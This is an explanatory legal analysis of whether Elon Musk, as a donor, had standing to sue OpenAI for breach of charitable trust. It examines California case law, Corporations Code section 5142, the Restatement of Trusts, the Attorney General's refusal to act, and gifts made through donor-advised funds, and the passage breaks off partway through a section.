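# Elon Musk's standing as a donor to sue OpenAI

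## What did Musk claim, and why was his right to sue in question?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in a federal court in California in August 2024 against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million while it was a young nonprofit. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had raised the money for a charity and then built a business with it. Before the court could decide whether that was true, it had to decide whether Musk had standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A person can lack standing even when the claim is sound. Musk's was in question because California leaves most of the policing of charities to its Attorney General, and a donor has no obvious role in enforcement after giving the money.

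### The dispute

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation headquartered in California. Its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it, said that it would fund artificial intelligence research and that the resulting technology would benefit the public. It would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" (open-sourcing means publishing something for anyone to use and adapt). The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quoted these clauses in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The words "seek to" and "when applicable" qualified the promise of openness. In April 2020 OpenAI removed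 "open source" from the certificate and said instead that it would seek to "distribute" the technology, according to its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), which asked the judge to rule without a trial.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would pay its investors and employees a capped return. Gonzalez Rogers later set out the undisputed facts about the subsidiary in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* on FindLaw: profits had to pass a cap of more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remainder, and the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially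 all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in California state court on February 29, 2024, over what he called OpenAI's "founding agreement". He withdrew that suit on June 11, the day before a hearing on the defendants' demurrer, an argument that a complaint is legally insufficient even if every fact it alleges is true. The judge therefore never ruled on the demurrer.

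The federal suit followed on August 5, and in November Musk expanded it to 26 claims. He added xAI and Shivon Zilis, an employee of his who had sat on OpenAI's board, as plaintiffs. The added defendants included Microsoft and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The suit included contract, fraud, antitrust, false advertising and racketeering claims. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted three times the value of his donations, which he then put at $44.6 million, and wanted OpenAI to publish the research behind its GPT-4 model. It also warned that donors who sue a charity to recover or redirect their money usually fail.

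Musk and his co-plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct before trial and that judges grant only on a strong showing. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on March 4, 2025. She rejected the antitrust parts for lack of evidence or standing, but took the charitable trust claim more seriously. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up", but found that if one did, stopping a breach would serve the public. She thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028, and offered an early trial on the trust claim, possibly with the related contract claims, if the parties left the rest for later.

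Musk then lost one contract claim and dropped the other. On May 1, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract, meaning one stated in words. Both sides agreed that no single document contained the bargain, and she did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract, but later made him choose between that theory and unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that the other side cannot fairly keep. He chose unjust enrichment on October 9, 2025. Eight days later, OpenAI told the court that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely".

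That was a partisan way of putting it, but the choice did leave breach of charitable trust at the centre of the case. It was the only claim directly about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose. A charitable trust is a legally enforceable duty to use property for a charitable purpose. To prove that one exists, a plaintiff must show an intention to create it, some property and a charitable purpose, but not a signed agreement. Two other surviving claims relied on the trust claim. Musk accused OpenAI of constructive fraud, a misleading breach of a duty of loyalty, based on the duty that the trust would create. He also accused Microsoft of helping Altman and Brockman to breach that duty. His remaining claims, fraud and unjust enrichment, depended on what the founders had promised him and what he had paid.

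But a charity owes such a duty to the public. A trust's settlor is the person whose property and intention create it, and a settlor who gives property away permanently is not one of the people the trust is meant to benefit.

### Who may sue a charity

An ordinary family trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charity's beneficiaries are not named individually. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), for example, identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". If all of them could sue, a charity might spend its funds on lawyers, so the law makes a public official responsible for suing on their behalf.

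California's statutes of 1931 and 1947 gave the power to sue to the Attorney General alone. The courts had a somewhat wider rule, under which only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a right to get the charitable property back could object to its use. The Supreme Court of California repeated that rule in *Holt* (1964), where it let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority. The judges worried about "harassing litigation", but they also doubted that one office could notice every abuse. The number of charities supports that doubt. According to Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, California's register lists more than 110,000 charities with assets of over $850 billion, and the Attorney General told her court that he could not "work alone".

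In 1978 the legislature wrote a longer list of people who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. The list is now in section 5142(a) of the Corporations Code, which Public.Law reproduces in *Corporations Code section 5142*, and it does not include the words "donor" or "settlor".

| Who may sue under section 5142(a) | Musk's position |
|---|---|
| (1) The corporation, or a member suing in its name | OpenAI was a defendant; Musk's membership ended in February 2018 |
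| (2) An officer of the corporation | Not an officer |
| (3) A director of the corporation | Left the board in February 2018 |
| (4) A person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets | In dispute |
| (5) The Attorney General, or a person he has made a relator | Refused in April 2025 |

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers considered whether Musk and Zilis could sue as members under a neighbouring provision, section 5233, which covers directors who deal with the charity for their own profit. That section also lets a member sue in the corporation's name. Musk had been a member until 2018 and Zilis until 2023, but the judge ruled that past membership was not enough. In May she dismissed their other claims on OpenAI's behalf for the same reason.

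Musk might have hoped that his years as a director would give him a better claim to standing, because the Supreme Court of California had recently let a director continue her suit after she lost her seat. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego. In May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November they re-elected one another but not her, and two lower courts had held that she lost her standing along with her seat.

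Guerrero and her colleagues reversed the lower courts' decision. The statute allows a director to "bring an action", which means to start one. The rule for shareholders of ordinary companies is stricter because it covers suits "instituted or maintained", so it applies to continuing a suit as well as starting one. Guerrero also pointed out that under the lower courts' reading, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by voting the plaintiff off the board.

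None of this helps Musk, because the court required Turner to be a director on the day she sued. She was one, but Musk had resigned more than six years before he first sued, and nobody had removed him to stop a lawsuit.

That left the fourth entry, an interest in the assets. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in March 2025 that any standing of Musk's "must come from an interest in OpenAI's assets". He had trouble showing any of the three kinds of interest. A reversionary interest is a right to get the property back if the recipient breaks the terms of the gift, and OpenAI told the court that Musk conceded he had none. He had given up his contract claims by October 2025, though he still argued that something like a contract existed. A property interest was hard to show because his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries that took ownership of it. To qualify under this entry, he needed the judge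 to accept that a settlor's connection to his own gift is the kind of interest required.

Even a plaintiff who qualifies must give the Attorney General notice, and the Attorney General may then join the case. Subdivision (b), available on FindLaw, also bars a court from cancelling a contract if a party to it paid in good faith without actual notice of the trust's restrictions. Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI's duties to its donors could therefore have mattered to any attempt to cancel its deals with OpenAI.

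### What the Attorney General did

Section 5233 allows members, directors and others to sue over self-dealing only if the Attorney General is a party, so Musk tried to bring Attorney General Bonta into the suit. He asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff and, when he got no answer, named him as a defendant in November 2024. Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case, and she found the request moot because the self-dealing claim had already failed.

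Musk and Zilis also applied to become relators, private persons whom the Attorney General authorises to sue over a charity. Relator status would have put Musk under the fifth entry on the list, whether or not the law let donors sue. Bonta's office refused on April 14, 2025, and the defendants gave the judge the refusal letter the next day with OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Supervising Deputy Attorney General Caitlin Noble explained the office's refusal by writing that the proposed action did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, a group of investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.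 In Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. This answers the point about the bid fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that the owner of a rival company was asking to sue in the state's name. Musk asked the office to reconsider, and in June Noble answered that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

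None of the reported reasons was a finding that OpenAI had adhered to its purposes. Bonta was himself examining the planned restructuring with Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, and under their pressure OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 both officials allowed a revised restructuring, in which the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose.

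Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings secured much the same ones:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, and on questions of safety and security its directors may consider only that mission.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
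- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them. Bonta would be warned of a change of control and reserved all his rights, but the agreement gives him no express veto. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* feared that the for-profit company could end up in charge in practice.

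Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. The agreement gave him some support on the narrow legal point, because Bonta and OpenAI accepted that it would not settle their rights in any other litigation. Musk could continue his suit, but he would have to do so without the state and on the basis of his own donations. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on his standing on March 4, 2025 and again on January 15, 2026. On May 18, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late.

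## Does California law let a donor enforce a charitable trust?

Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025, and again in January 2026, that a settlor may sue over a breach of the trust his gift created, and she treated Musk as a settlor. Several older California decisions deny settlors that right, and the settlors and donors who won in later decisions had reserved rights in writing. However, courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of trust law, and the Institute has changed its position in favour of settlors. Her ruling was defensible, but it was less firmly grounded in California law than she made it sound.

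### What the California courts had decided

Both sides relied on *Holt*, the 1964 decision that let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority. The charity was a college that had trained osteopaths since 1914 and raised donations for that work. Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of the trustees resolved to change the college's name and seek approval as an ordinary medical school. Three of the 26 sued. The Attorney General had not authorized them to sue in his name as relators, and he declined to act because he thought the change would not harm the public interest. Traynor (1964), writing for the court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, called this public-interest test "clearly incorrect". A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit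 the public.

OpenAI quoted *Holt* for the older rule that anyone who objects to the use of trust property must have "some definite interest in the property". Traynor was quoting that rule from *O'Hara v. Grand Lodge*, which the same court had decided in 1931, to show that the Attorney General was not the only person who could sue. The rule still counts against Musk, because Traynor quoted it with approval and did not loosen it.

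Musk's side could cite a different passage in *Holt*, where Traynor wrote that, besides the public's interest, there was "the interest of donors" who had directed their gifts to particular charitable purposes. But the plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, so the court did not need to decide whether a donor could sue. That makes the passage what lawyers call dicta, which later courts may disregard. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged this when she cited it.

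A donor did win in 2005. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation had given the UCLA Foundation $1 million for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery. The signed agreement set out the professor's qualifications and required yearly accounts. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the medical school at the University of California, San Francisco. L.B. sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had given the post to an unqualified person despite objections from L.B. and the Attorney General. UCLA replied that only the Attorney General could sue, and the trial court agreed.

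In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, Vogel (2005) reversed that decision, mainly on contract law grounds. Vogel held that the agreement was a conditional contract, not a charitable trust, so the donor could enforce it as a party. Vogel added that even if the gift had created a trust, the Attorney General's powers would not "in this type of case" have stopped the donor from suing.

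The weight of that passage is debatable. Vogel said at the start that the donor had standing "in either event", which suggests a second ground for the decision. But Yegan (2007), in *Patton v. Sherwood*, called the passage dicta.

OpenAI cited *Patton* against Musk, although the settlor won that case. Lowell Patton and his wife had put minor-league baseball stock worth $2.4 million into three trusts, which would pay their children an income and later pass the remainder to four charities. The trust documents let Patton replace the trustees, change the charities and object to the accounts. When he accused the trustees of charging excessive fees, they argued that he had no standing to object. The court accepted the "well established" rule that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot enforce a charitable trust "independently of the Attorney General". But it held that Patton had standing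 because the trust documents reserved his power to object.

The trustees had also relied on four decisions, from 1931, 1958, 1978 and 1979, that denied standing to settlors or donors, including *O'Hara*. Yegan answered that all four came before a 1983 statute under which the beneficiaries of a charitable trust include "any person entitled to enforce the trust". The statute weakens the old cases somewhat, but its wording is circular because it does not identify who is entitled. Patton was entitled because of what he had written into his trusts, and Musk had no comparable document.

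OpenAI took its quotation of the rule in *Patton* from a federal decision, *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016), and the quotation left out the words "independently of the Attorney General". The omission made little difference, since Musk was suing without the Attorney General. *Horiike* mattered more for its reading of *L.B. Research*. According to OpenAI, the judges in *Horiike* and *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media* (2025) both concluded that *L.B. Research* did not allow a donor without a reversionary interest to enforce a charitable trust. Both decisions came from the federal trial court for the Central District of California, so they did not bind Gonzalez Rogers, but they were the closest thing OpenAI had to a direct answer to *L.B. Research*.

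### The change in the Restatement

Under section 391 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, the Attorney General, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest may sue to enforce a charitable trust, but "persons who have no special interest" and "the settlor" may not. Section 94 of the third Restatement, from 2012, lets the settlor sue too. According to an official comment, every settlor has a special interest in seeing the trust's charitable purposes carried out. The Institute reasoned that society should honour the reasonable expectations of settlors and donors, and that charitable trusts need better enforcement.

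Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first adopted the newer rule in footnote 11 of her March 2025 order denying Musk a preliminary injunction. She wrote that she knew the Restatements differed and that some California authorities followed the Third Restatement, but she didn't name those authorities. She found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction" and told the parties she needed no further briefing on the point.

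OpenAI raised the issue again in October 2025. Its lawyers argued that a federal court deciding a question of state law must apply the law as it stands and not predict changes. They said no California court had adopted the third Restatement's rule on settlors. They also quoted the Institute's comment that the rule was "a departure from the general insistence of traditional trust doctrine".

In the January 2026 order, published on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that this argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law". She reasoned that *Holt* had made the second Restatement part of California trust law, and that California courts now use the updated provisions of the third, which they need not adopt one by one. California's Probate Code also makes the common law of trusts part of state law, and the courts have treated that law as evolving.

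The problem with this reasoning is that *Holt* cited section 391 specifically. If *Holt* made that section part of California law, it presumably adopted its exclusion of settlors too. A later court could replace the exclusion with the new rule, but the cases Gonzalez Rogers cited do not show that one had. In one of them, *Carne v. Worthington* (2016), the court said only that California judges "may look to" the third Restatement for guidance.

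Gonzalez Rogers's main authority was a Court of Appeal decision about Narcotics Anonymous, available as *Ruling on Appeal Aug2022* (2022). A regional group had sued over a trust and claimed to be its settlor. The court held that it was not, because the trust document gave that role to the fellowship as a whole, acting through delegates. The group could not rely on a special interest either, because that doctrine does not cover revocable trusts like this one. The court used section 94 to define a special interest, which supports Gonzalez Rogers's general point about the third Restatement. But as OpenAI pointed out, the court did not need to decide whether the settlor of an irrevocable charitable trust may sue.

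Gonzalez Rogers also wrote that the third Restatement "clarified" the law, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's own word, "departure". She relied on *L.B. Research* to say that California courts had long let settlors sue if they kept a special interest. The four decisions listed in *Patton* reached the opposite conclusion.

### Did the UCLA donor have a right to the money?

OpenAI argued that the donor in *L.B. Research* had a reversionary interest, so the case fitted the old rule. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, never back to the donor. She thought Musk had kept "a similar advisement interest".

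She was right about the facts of the agreement. Even if cardiothoracic surgery disappeared from the whole university system, the university's president could choose a new purpose for the fund after considering L.B.'s wishes. L.B. had no right to a refund. That makes Vogel's passage on trusts more useful to Musk than OpenAI acknowledged, because Vogel quoted the "definite interest" rule in full and would still have let this donor sue.

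But Vogel treated the transfer to San Francisco as a forfeiture by UCLA, and L.B. could insist on it because a signed agreement required it. Musk had no such agreement. Vogel did not say whether "in this type of case" meant any gift for a stated purpose, as Gonzalez Rogers assumed, or only a gift with written consequences for breaking its terms, which is closer to OpenAI's reading. Gonzalez Rogers also presented *L.B. Research* as a case about enforcing a trust, without mentioning that Vogel had found a contract instead.

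The judge also reasoned that Musk could sue because he had a special interest of his own. She again relied partly on the Restatement's comment that all settlors have one, and that reason fails if California has not adopted the new rule. Her other reasons were specific to Musk. She wrote that he had kept a right to advise and that he argued "with some factual support" that he had attached conditions to his gifts. For the right to advise, she cited the same exhibits she had cited earlier for his donor-advised funds, the accounts at other charities through which he gave some of the money. A right to recommend that those charities send money to OpenAI is not obviously a right to advise OpenAI on how to spend it. His claim to have attached conditions is the better argument, because it makes him more like the donors Traynor had in mind.

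Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss *Patton*, *O'Hara* or *Horiike*, although OpenAI had cited *Patton* and *Horiike* and had relied on the sentence from *O'Hara*. She also wrote that OpenAI had cited "no new case law" since her first ruling, but its motion cited *Jimirro*, which a judge decided on April 4, 2025, a month after that ruling. These omissions do not prove her wrong. *Patton* can be read in Musk's favour, as a sign that California courts no longer apply the old rule strictly, and she could have distinguished the two federal cases, *Horiike* and *Jimirro*, or disagreed with them. But her order does not mention that a California appellate court had called the rule against settlors well established as recently as 2007.

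The "modern trend" has a similar gap. OpenAI quoted the legal scholar Iris Goodwin, who wrote in 2005 that "nearly all the modern American authorities" refused to let a donor enforce even a restricted gift, unless the gift document expressly kept a right to take the property back. Her survey predates the third Restatement, and the law may well have changed since then, but Gonzalez Rogers cited no decisions from other states to show that it had.

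### The statute and OpenAI's Delaware charter

Musk also claimed standing under section 5142, whose list of plaintiffs includes anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets. OpenAI replied that the section did not apply to it, because it was formed in Delaware.

Part of this argument was about the statute's wording. In that part of the Corporations Code, "corporation" means a nonprofit public benefit corporation formed under the same part or expressly subject to it. A separate chapter covers corporations from outside California, and it does not apply section 5142 to them. Nearby sections mention "foreign" corporations where the legislature wanted to include them. OpenAI added that no court had ever applied section 5142 to a corporation formed outside California.

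OpenAI also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a single state, normally the one where a corporation was formed, governs relations among the corporation and its directors, officers and members. Without the doctrine, a corporation that worked in many states could face conflicting rules about what its board may do. Section 5142 is an exception to a neighbouring section on acts that exceed a corporation's powers, and OpenAI argued that such acts were a classic internal matter.

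Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in a footnote. She wrote that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters and main activities there, and had allegedly breached its duties there. She also noted that local law can govern a corporation's contracts, wrongful acts and transfers of property. Her citations included *State Farm v. Superior Court* (2003), which OpenAI had also cited for the doctrine.

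Her reasoning is persuasive on whether California may regulate OpenAI's use of its charitable property. Donors and the public have a stake in that property, so a dispute over it is not purely internal. But she did not answer the argument about the statute's wording. Even if California has the power to apply such a statute to a Delaware corporation, section 5142 may be worded to cover only California corporations. OpenAI did not stand to gain much from winning this point. If section 5142 did not cover OpenAI, OpenAI could not have used the section's list of who may sue to exclude Musk, and his standing would have depended entirely on the case law about settlors and special interests.

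Even if the section applied, Musk needed one of the interests it lists. Gonzalez Rogers found that he qualified "given his special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest". The list does not include the words "special interest", so his standing under the section had to depend mainly on the quasi-contractual interest.

Musk's unjust enrichment claim rested on a quasi-contract, an obligation that a court imposes without any actual agreement. OpenAI argued that by choosing that claim over his contract claim, he had given up any contractual interest. It quoted an earlier order of the court, under which that choice meant abandoning his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties".

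The judge's view has some support. In the same January order, she described Musk's unjust enrichment claim, which was going to trial, as resting on an alleged implied agreement that OpenAI had failed to keep, so in a loose sense he still had a claim based on a bargain. But the statute requires a contractual *interest in the assets* of the trust. A claim to recover the value of a benefit is normally a claim against whoever received it, and does not give the claimant a share in particular property. Gonzalez Rogers did not explain how such a claim could amount to an interest in the trust's assets, and her use of "arguable" suggests that she was less sure here than about settlors.

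Musk also relied on a California law on charitable fundraising. OpenAI answered that the law only restates existing trust law and does not let anyone new sue, and that it does not cover requests for money among a charity's own members. Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Musk in January without discussing the fundraising law.

### Should donors be able to sue?

The practical argument for donor suits is that the Attorney General cannot enforce charitable trusts alone. The California Supreme Court gave this reason in *Holt* and repeated it in *Turner*, which the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Law* quotes. Traynor added that the office might not know a charity well enough to see the damage, and might find it burdensome to sue except in serious cases. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law-journal article about standing in California, says more bluntly that with the resources the state provides, enforcing charitable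 gifts "is not and in reality cannot be a priority". A large donor often knows what the charity promised and has a reason to check. Yegan added that people may give more readily if they can make sure their money goes where they intended.

The usual objection to donor suits is that they could be used to harass trustees. Yegan quoted an earlier decision, *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), on the need to protect trustees from "vexatious litigation" by a large and changing class of the public. Gonzalez Rogers thought *Holt* was concerned mainly with suits by the general public, and people who gave money for a stated purpose are a smaller and more identifiable group. But Traynor accepted suits by trustees because trustees are few and have a duty to look after the charity, whereas a popular charity may have thousands of donors, who have no such duty.

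Musk's position makes the objection more serious. OpenAI called him "a frustrated commercial competitor" who wanted to slow it down. A settlor's motives play no part in the third Restatement's rule as Gonzalez Rogers applied it, but the Attorney General could consider Musk's private interests when deciding whether to make him a relator, and did. A court that lets settlors sue therefore gives up screening that the state would otherwise do. A rival's complaint about a breach of trust may still be right, though, and a rival may be the only donor with enough money to pursue it.

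Another worry is the dead hand, lawyers' term for the control that past owners keep over property they no longer have. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody used the phrase in the title of a 2007 article on donor standing, which she called a "conundrum". Charities sometimes need to change course, and donors who can sue may resist a change that the board and the Attorney General both accept. This objection is easy to overstate, though, because donor standing only changes who can enforce the original purpose. A charity must already use a gift for the purpose for which it received it, whoever can sue, and courts can approve a new purpose in some circumstances.

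The third Restatement also limits which gifts give a donor the right to sue under section 94. As Brody explained in a passage that OpenAI quoted, its commentary covers restricted gifts to a charitable corporation but not gifts for the corporation's general purposes. Even under the rule that Gonzalez Rogers adopted, Musk therefore had to show that he gave his money for something more specific than OpenAI's general purposes.

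## Did Musk's own gifts create a trust he could enforce?

No court answered this question. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Musk might have created a trust and could sue to enforce it, but the trial that followed was decided on a different issue. OpenAI had argued that Musk gave his money to other charities, which then gave it to OpenAI, and that nobody had limited the gifts to a purpose narrower than OpenAI's own. Her response to the argument about the other charities was plausible but incomplete. The evidence of a narrower purpose was thin, and the most direct evidence was Musk's own testimony.

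### Where the money went

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the January 2026 order on FindLaw. This included $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020, just under $10 million of which came after he left the board in February 2018. The remaining $25 million or so equals roughly five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI put its total donations from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, so Musk supplied more than a quarter of them.

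Accounts of how much Musk gave vary. In the March 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers wrote of Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations". She did not explain that figure, or why she used $38 million ten months later. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk posted in 2023 that he had given $100 million. On the witness stand he put the amount at $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. OpenAI answered that a trust needs property, and that skill and effort are not property. Musk had also bought Teslas for four OpenAI employees, but they received the cars as he intended, so he could not sue over them.

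None of the cash went directly from Musk to OpenAI. Before OpenAI was tax-exempt, it told him to give through YC.org, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a tax-exempt charity that receives gifts for a project that has no exemption of its own. YC.org assured Musk beforehand that it would "be able to grant funds to OpenAI". Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

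A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in, takes a tax deduction that year and later recommends which charities should receive it. *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explains that these funds attract donors because someone with an unusually high income in one year can make several years' donations at once and deduct them all from that income. In exchange, the sponsoring charity owns the money and may ignore the donor's recommendations. Musk's agreements with Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable".

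### OpenAI's argument that Musk was not the donor

Article III of the US Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to have personally suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. OpenAI argued that Musk had no such injury. To qualify for a tax deduction, it said, he had to give up ownership and control of the money, which then belonged to Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org. Those organizations made the gifts to OpenAI, so under this argument, Musk no longer had a legal interest in the money even if OpenAI later misused it.

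OpenAI drew the same conclusion from trust law. A settlor must own the property placed in trust, so the three intermediaries would be the settlors of any trust. OpenAI added that no court had ever let a person who gave through a donor-advised fund or fiscal sponsor sue the charity that ultimately received the money for breach of charitable trust.

Its main authority was *Pinkert*. Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued, claiming that Schwab Charitable paid excessive fees to its affiliate, the broker Charles Schwab & Co., and so left him less money to direct to charities. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to direct the money, only a right to give advice, and he did not claim that Schwab Charitable had refused to listen to his advice. He had also accepted the fees when he signed up. The judges did not decide whether a right to give advice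 is a property right, a contractual right or something else, and they did not consider whether California law would have let him sue.

The trial judge in Pinkert's case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California, wrote the sentence most useful to OpenAI. Her 2021 *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* dismissed the case because Pinkert "gave up title to and control of his donation" for an immediate tax deduction. Musk had done the same. Gonzalez Rogers cited the Ninth Circuit for that sentence, but the appeals court's narrower reasoning depended on whether Schwab Charitable had interfered with Pinkert's right to advise. She therefore had more room to rule for Musk than her citation suggests.

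### Why the judge let Musk sue anyway

Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons for treating Musk differently from Pinkert:

- Musk was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms of the gift, while Pinkert was suing his own fund over a side issue, its fees.
- Musk's claim rested on a right that he had kept and used, the right to recommend a gift to OpenAI.
- Beeler had said that Pinkert's case was unlike *L.B. Research*, the case of the UCLA donor, because that donor "gave a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction". Musk said that he had done so too.

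Musk and Pinkert did sue different parties. Pinkert had also agreed to pay fees, whereas Musk said he never agreed to what OpenAI did. But OpenAI thought that suing a different party made Musk's claim weaker, because he was one step further from the money than Pinkert.

The comparison with *L.B. Research* helps Musk only if his gifts were restricted, which OpenAI denied. Beeler made the comparison while discussing California law, after she had decided that Pinkert lacked standing under Article III. OpenAI and Gonzalez Rogers agreed that Musk's payments into the funds were unconditional. Any condition must therefore have come from a separate understanding between Musk and OpenAI, or from the funds when they passed the money on. OpenAI said there was no evidence that the funds had imposed one, and Gonzalez Rogers did not explain how a condition set by Musk could still have applied after the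 transfer.

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that her conclusion was "particularly true" because Musk had recommended the gifts and the funds had made them. She cited the deposition of Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, and noted that neither side had found a case in which an intermediary failed to pass the money on. This makes it realistic to call Musk the source of the gifts. If Vanguard had chosen OpenAI without hearing from him, he could hardly claim to have set the terms.

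But the same fact creates a problem under *Pinkert*, where the donor lost because nobody had interfered with his advice. Nobody interfered with Musk's advice either, and he had already used his right to advise by the time the money reached OpenAI. To find an injury, the judge had to assume that a donor who recommends a gift keeps some interest in what the recipient does with it, and neither *Pinkert* nor the tax statute establishes that.

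Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning fits the YC.org money even less well. She treated donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors alike. The tax statute expressly provides for donors to advise donor-advised funds, but OpenAI cited tax rules that require a fiscal sponsor to keep control of the money and choose the project independently of the donor.

She also did not specify Musk's injury. At a hearing in early February 2025, his lawyers had described the harm as the abuse of donated money and tax deductions. In her March order, she agreed that using "the public's money" to turn a nonprofit into a business would be a serious harm. But that would be an injury to taxpayers in general, and Article III requires a personal injury.

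Musk's claim that he had paid because of assurances that turned out to be false offered a better argument for standing. Judge Daniel Bress, who wrote separately in *Pinkert*, pointed out that Pinkert had not accused Schwab of misleading him into opening his account. Beeler thought the result might be different if a fund had broken specific promises to a donor, and she cited a 2018 case in which donors accused Fidelity's charitable fund of doing that. Musk made the same sort of accusation, though against OpenAI's founders rather than a fund. Gonzalez Rogers did not use this argument to support his standing.

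She relied instead on the practical concern that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce and go against what she called "the modern trend". The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI's argument would apply to anyone who gives through these funds. But a trend in state trust law cannot relax a constitutional requirement. Beeler had quoted the US Supreme Court's statement that "standing in federal court is a question of federal law, not state law."

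### A gift to a charity, or a gift for a purpose?

Even a donor with standing needs a trust to enforce. Under a comment to section 28 of the third Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is made "for a specific purpose, such as to support medical research", but not if the charity may use it for its general purposes.

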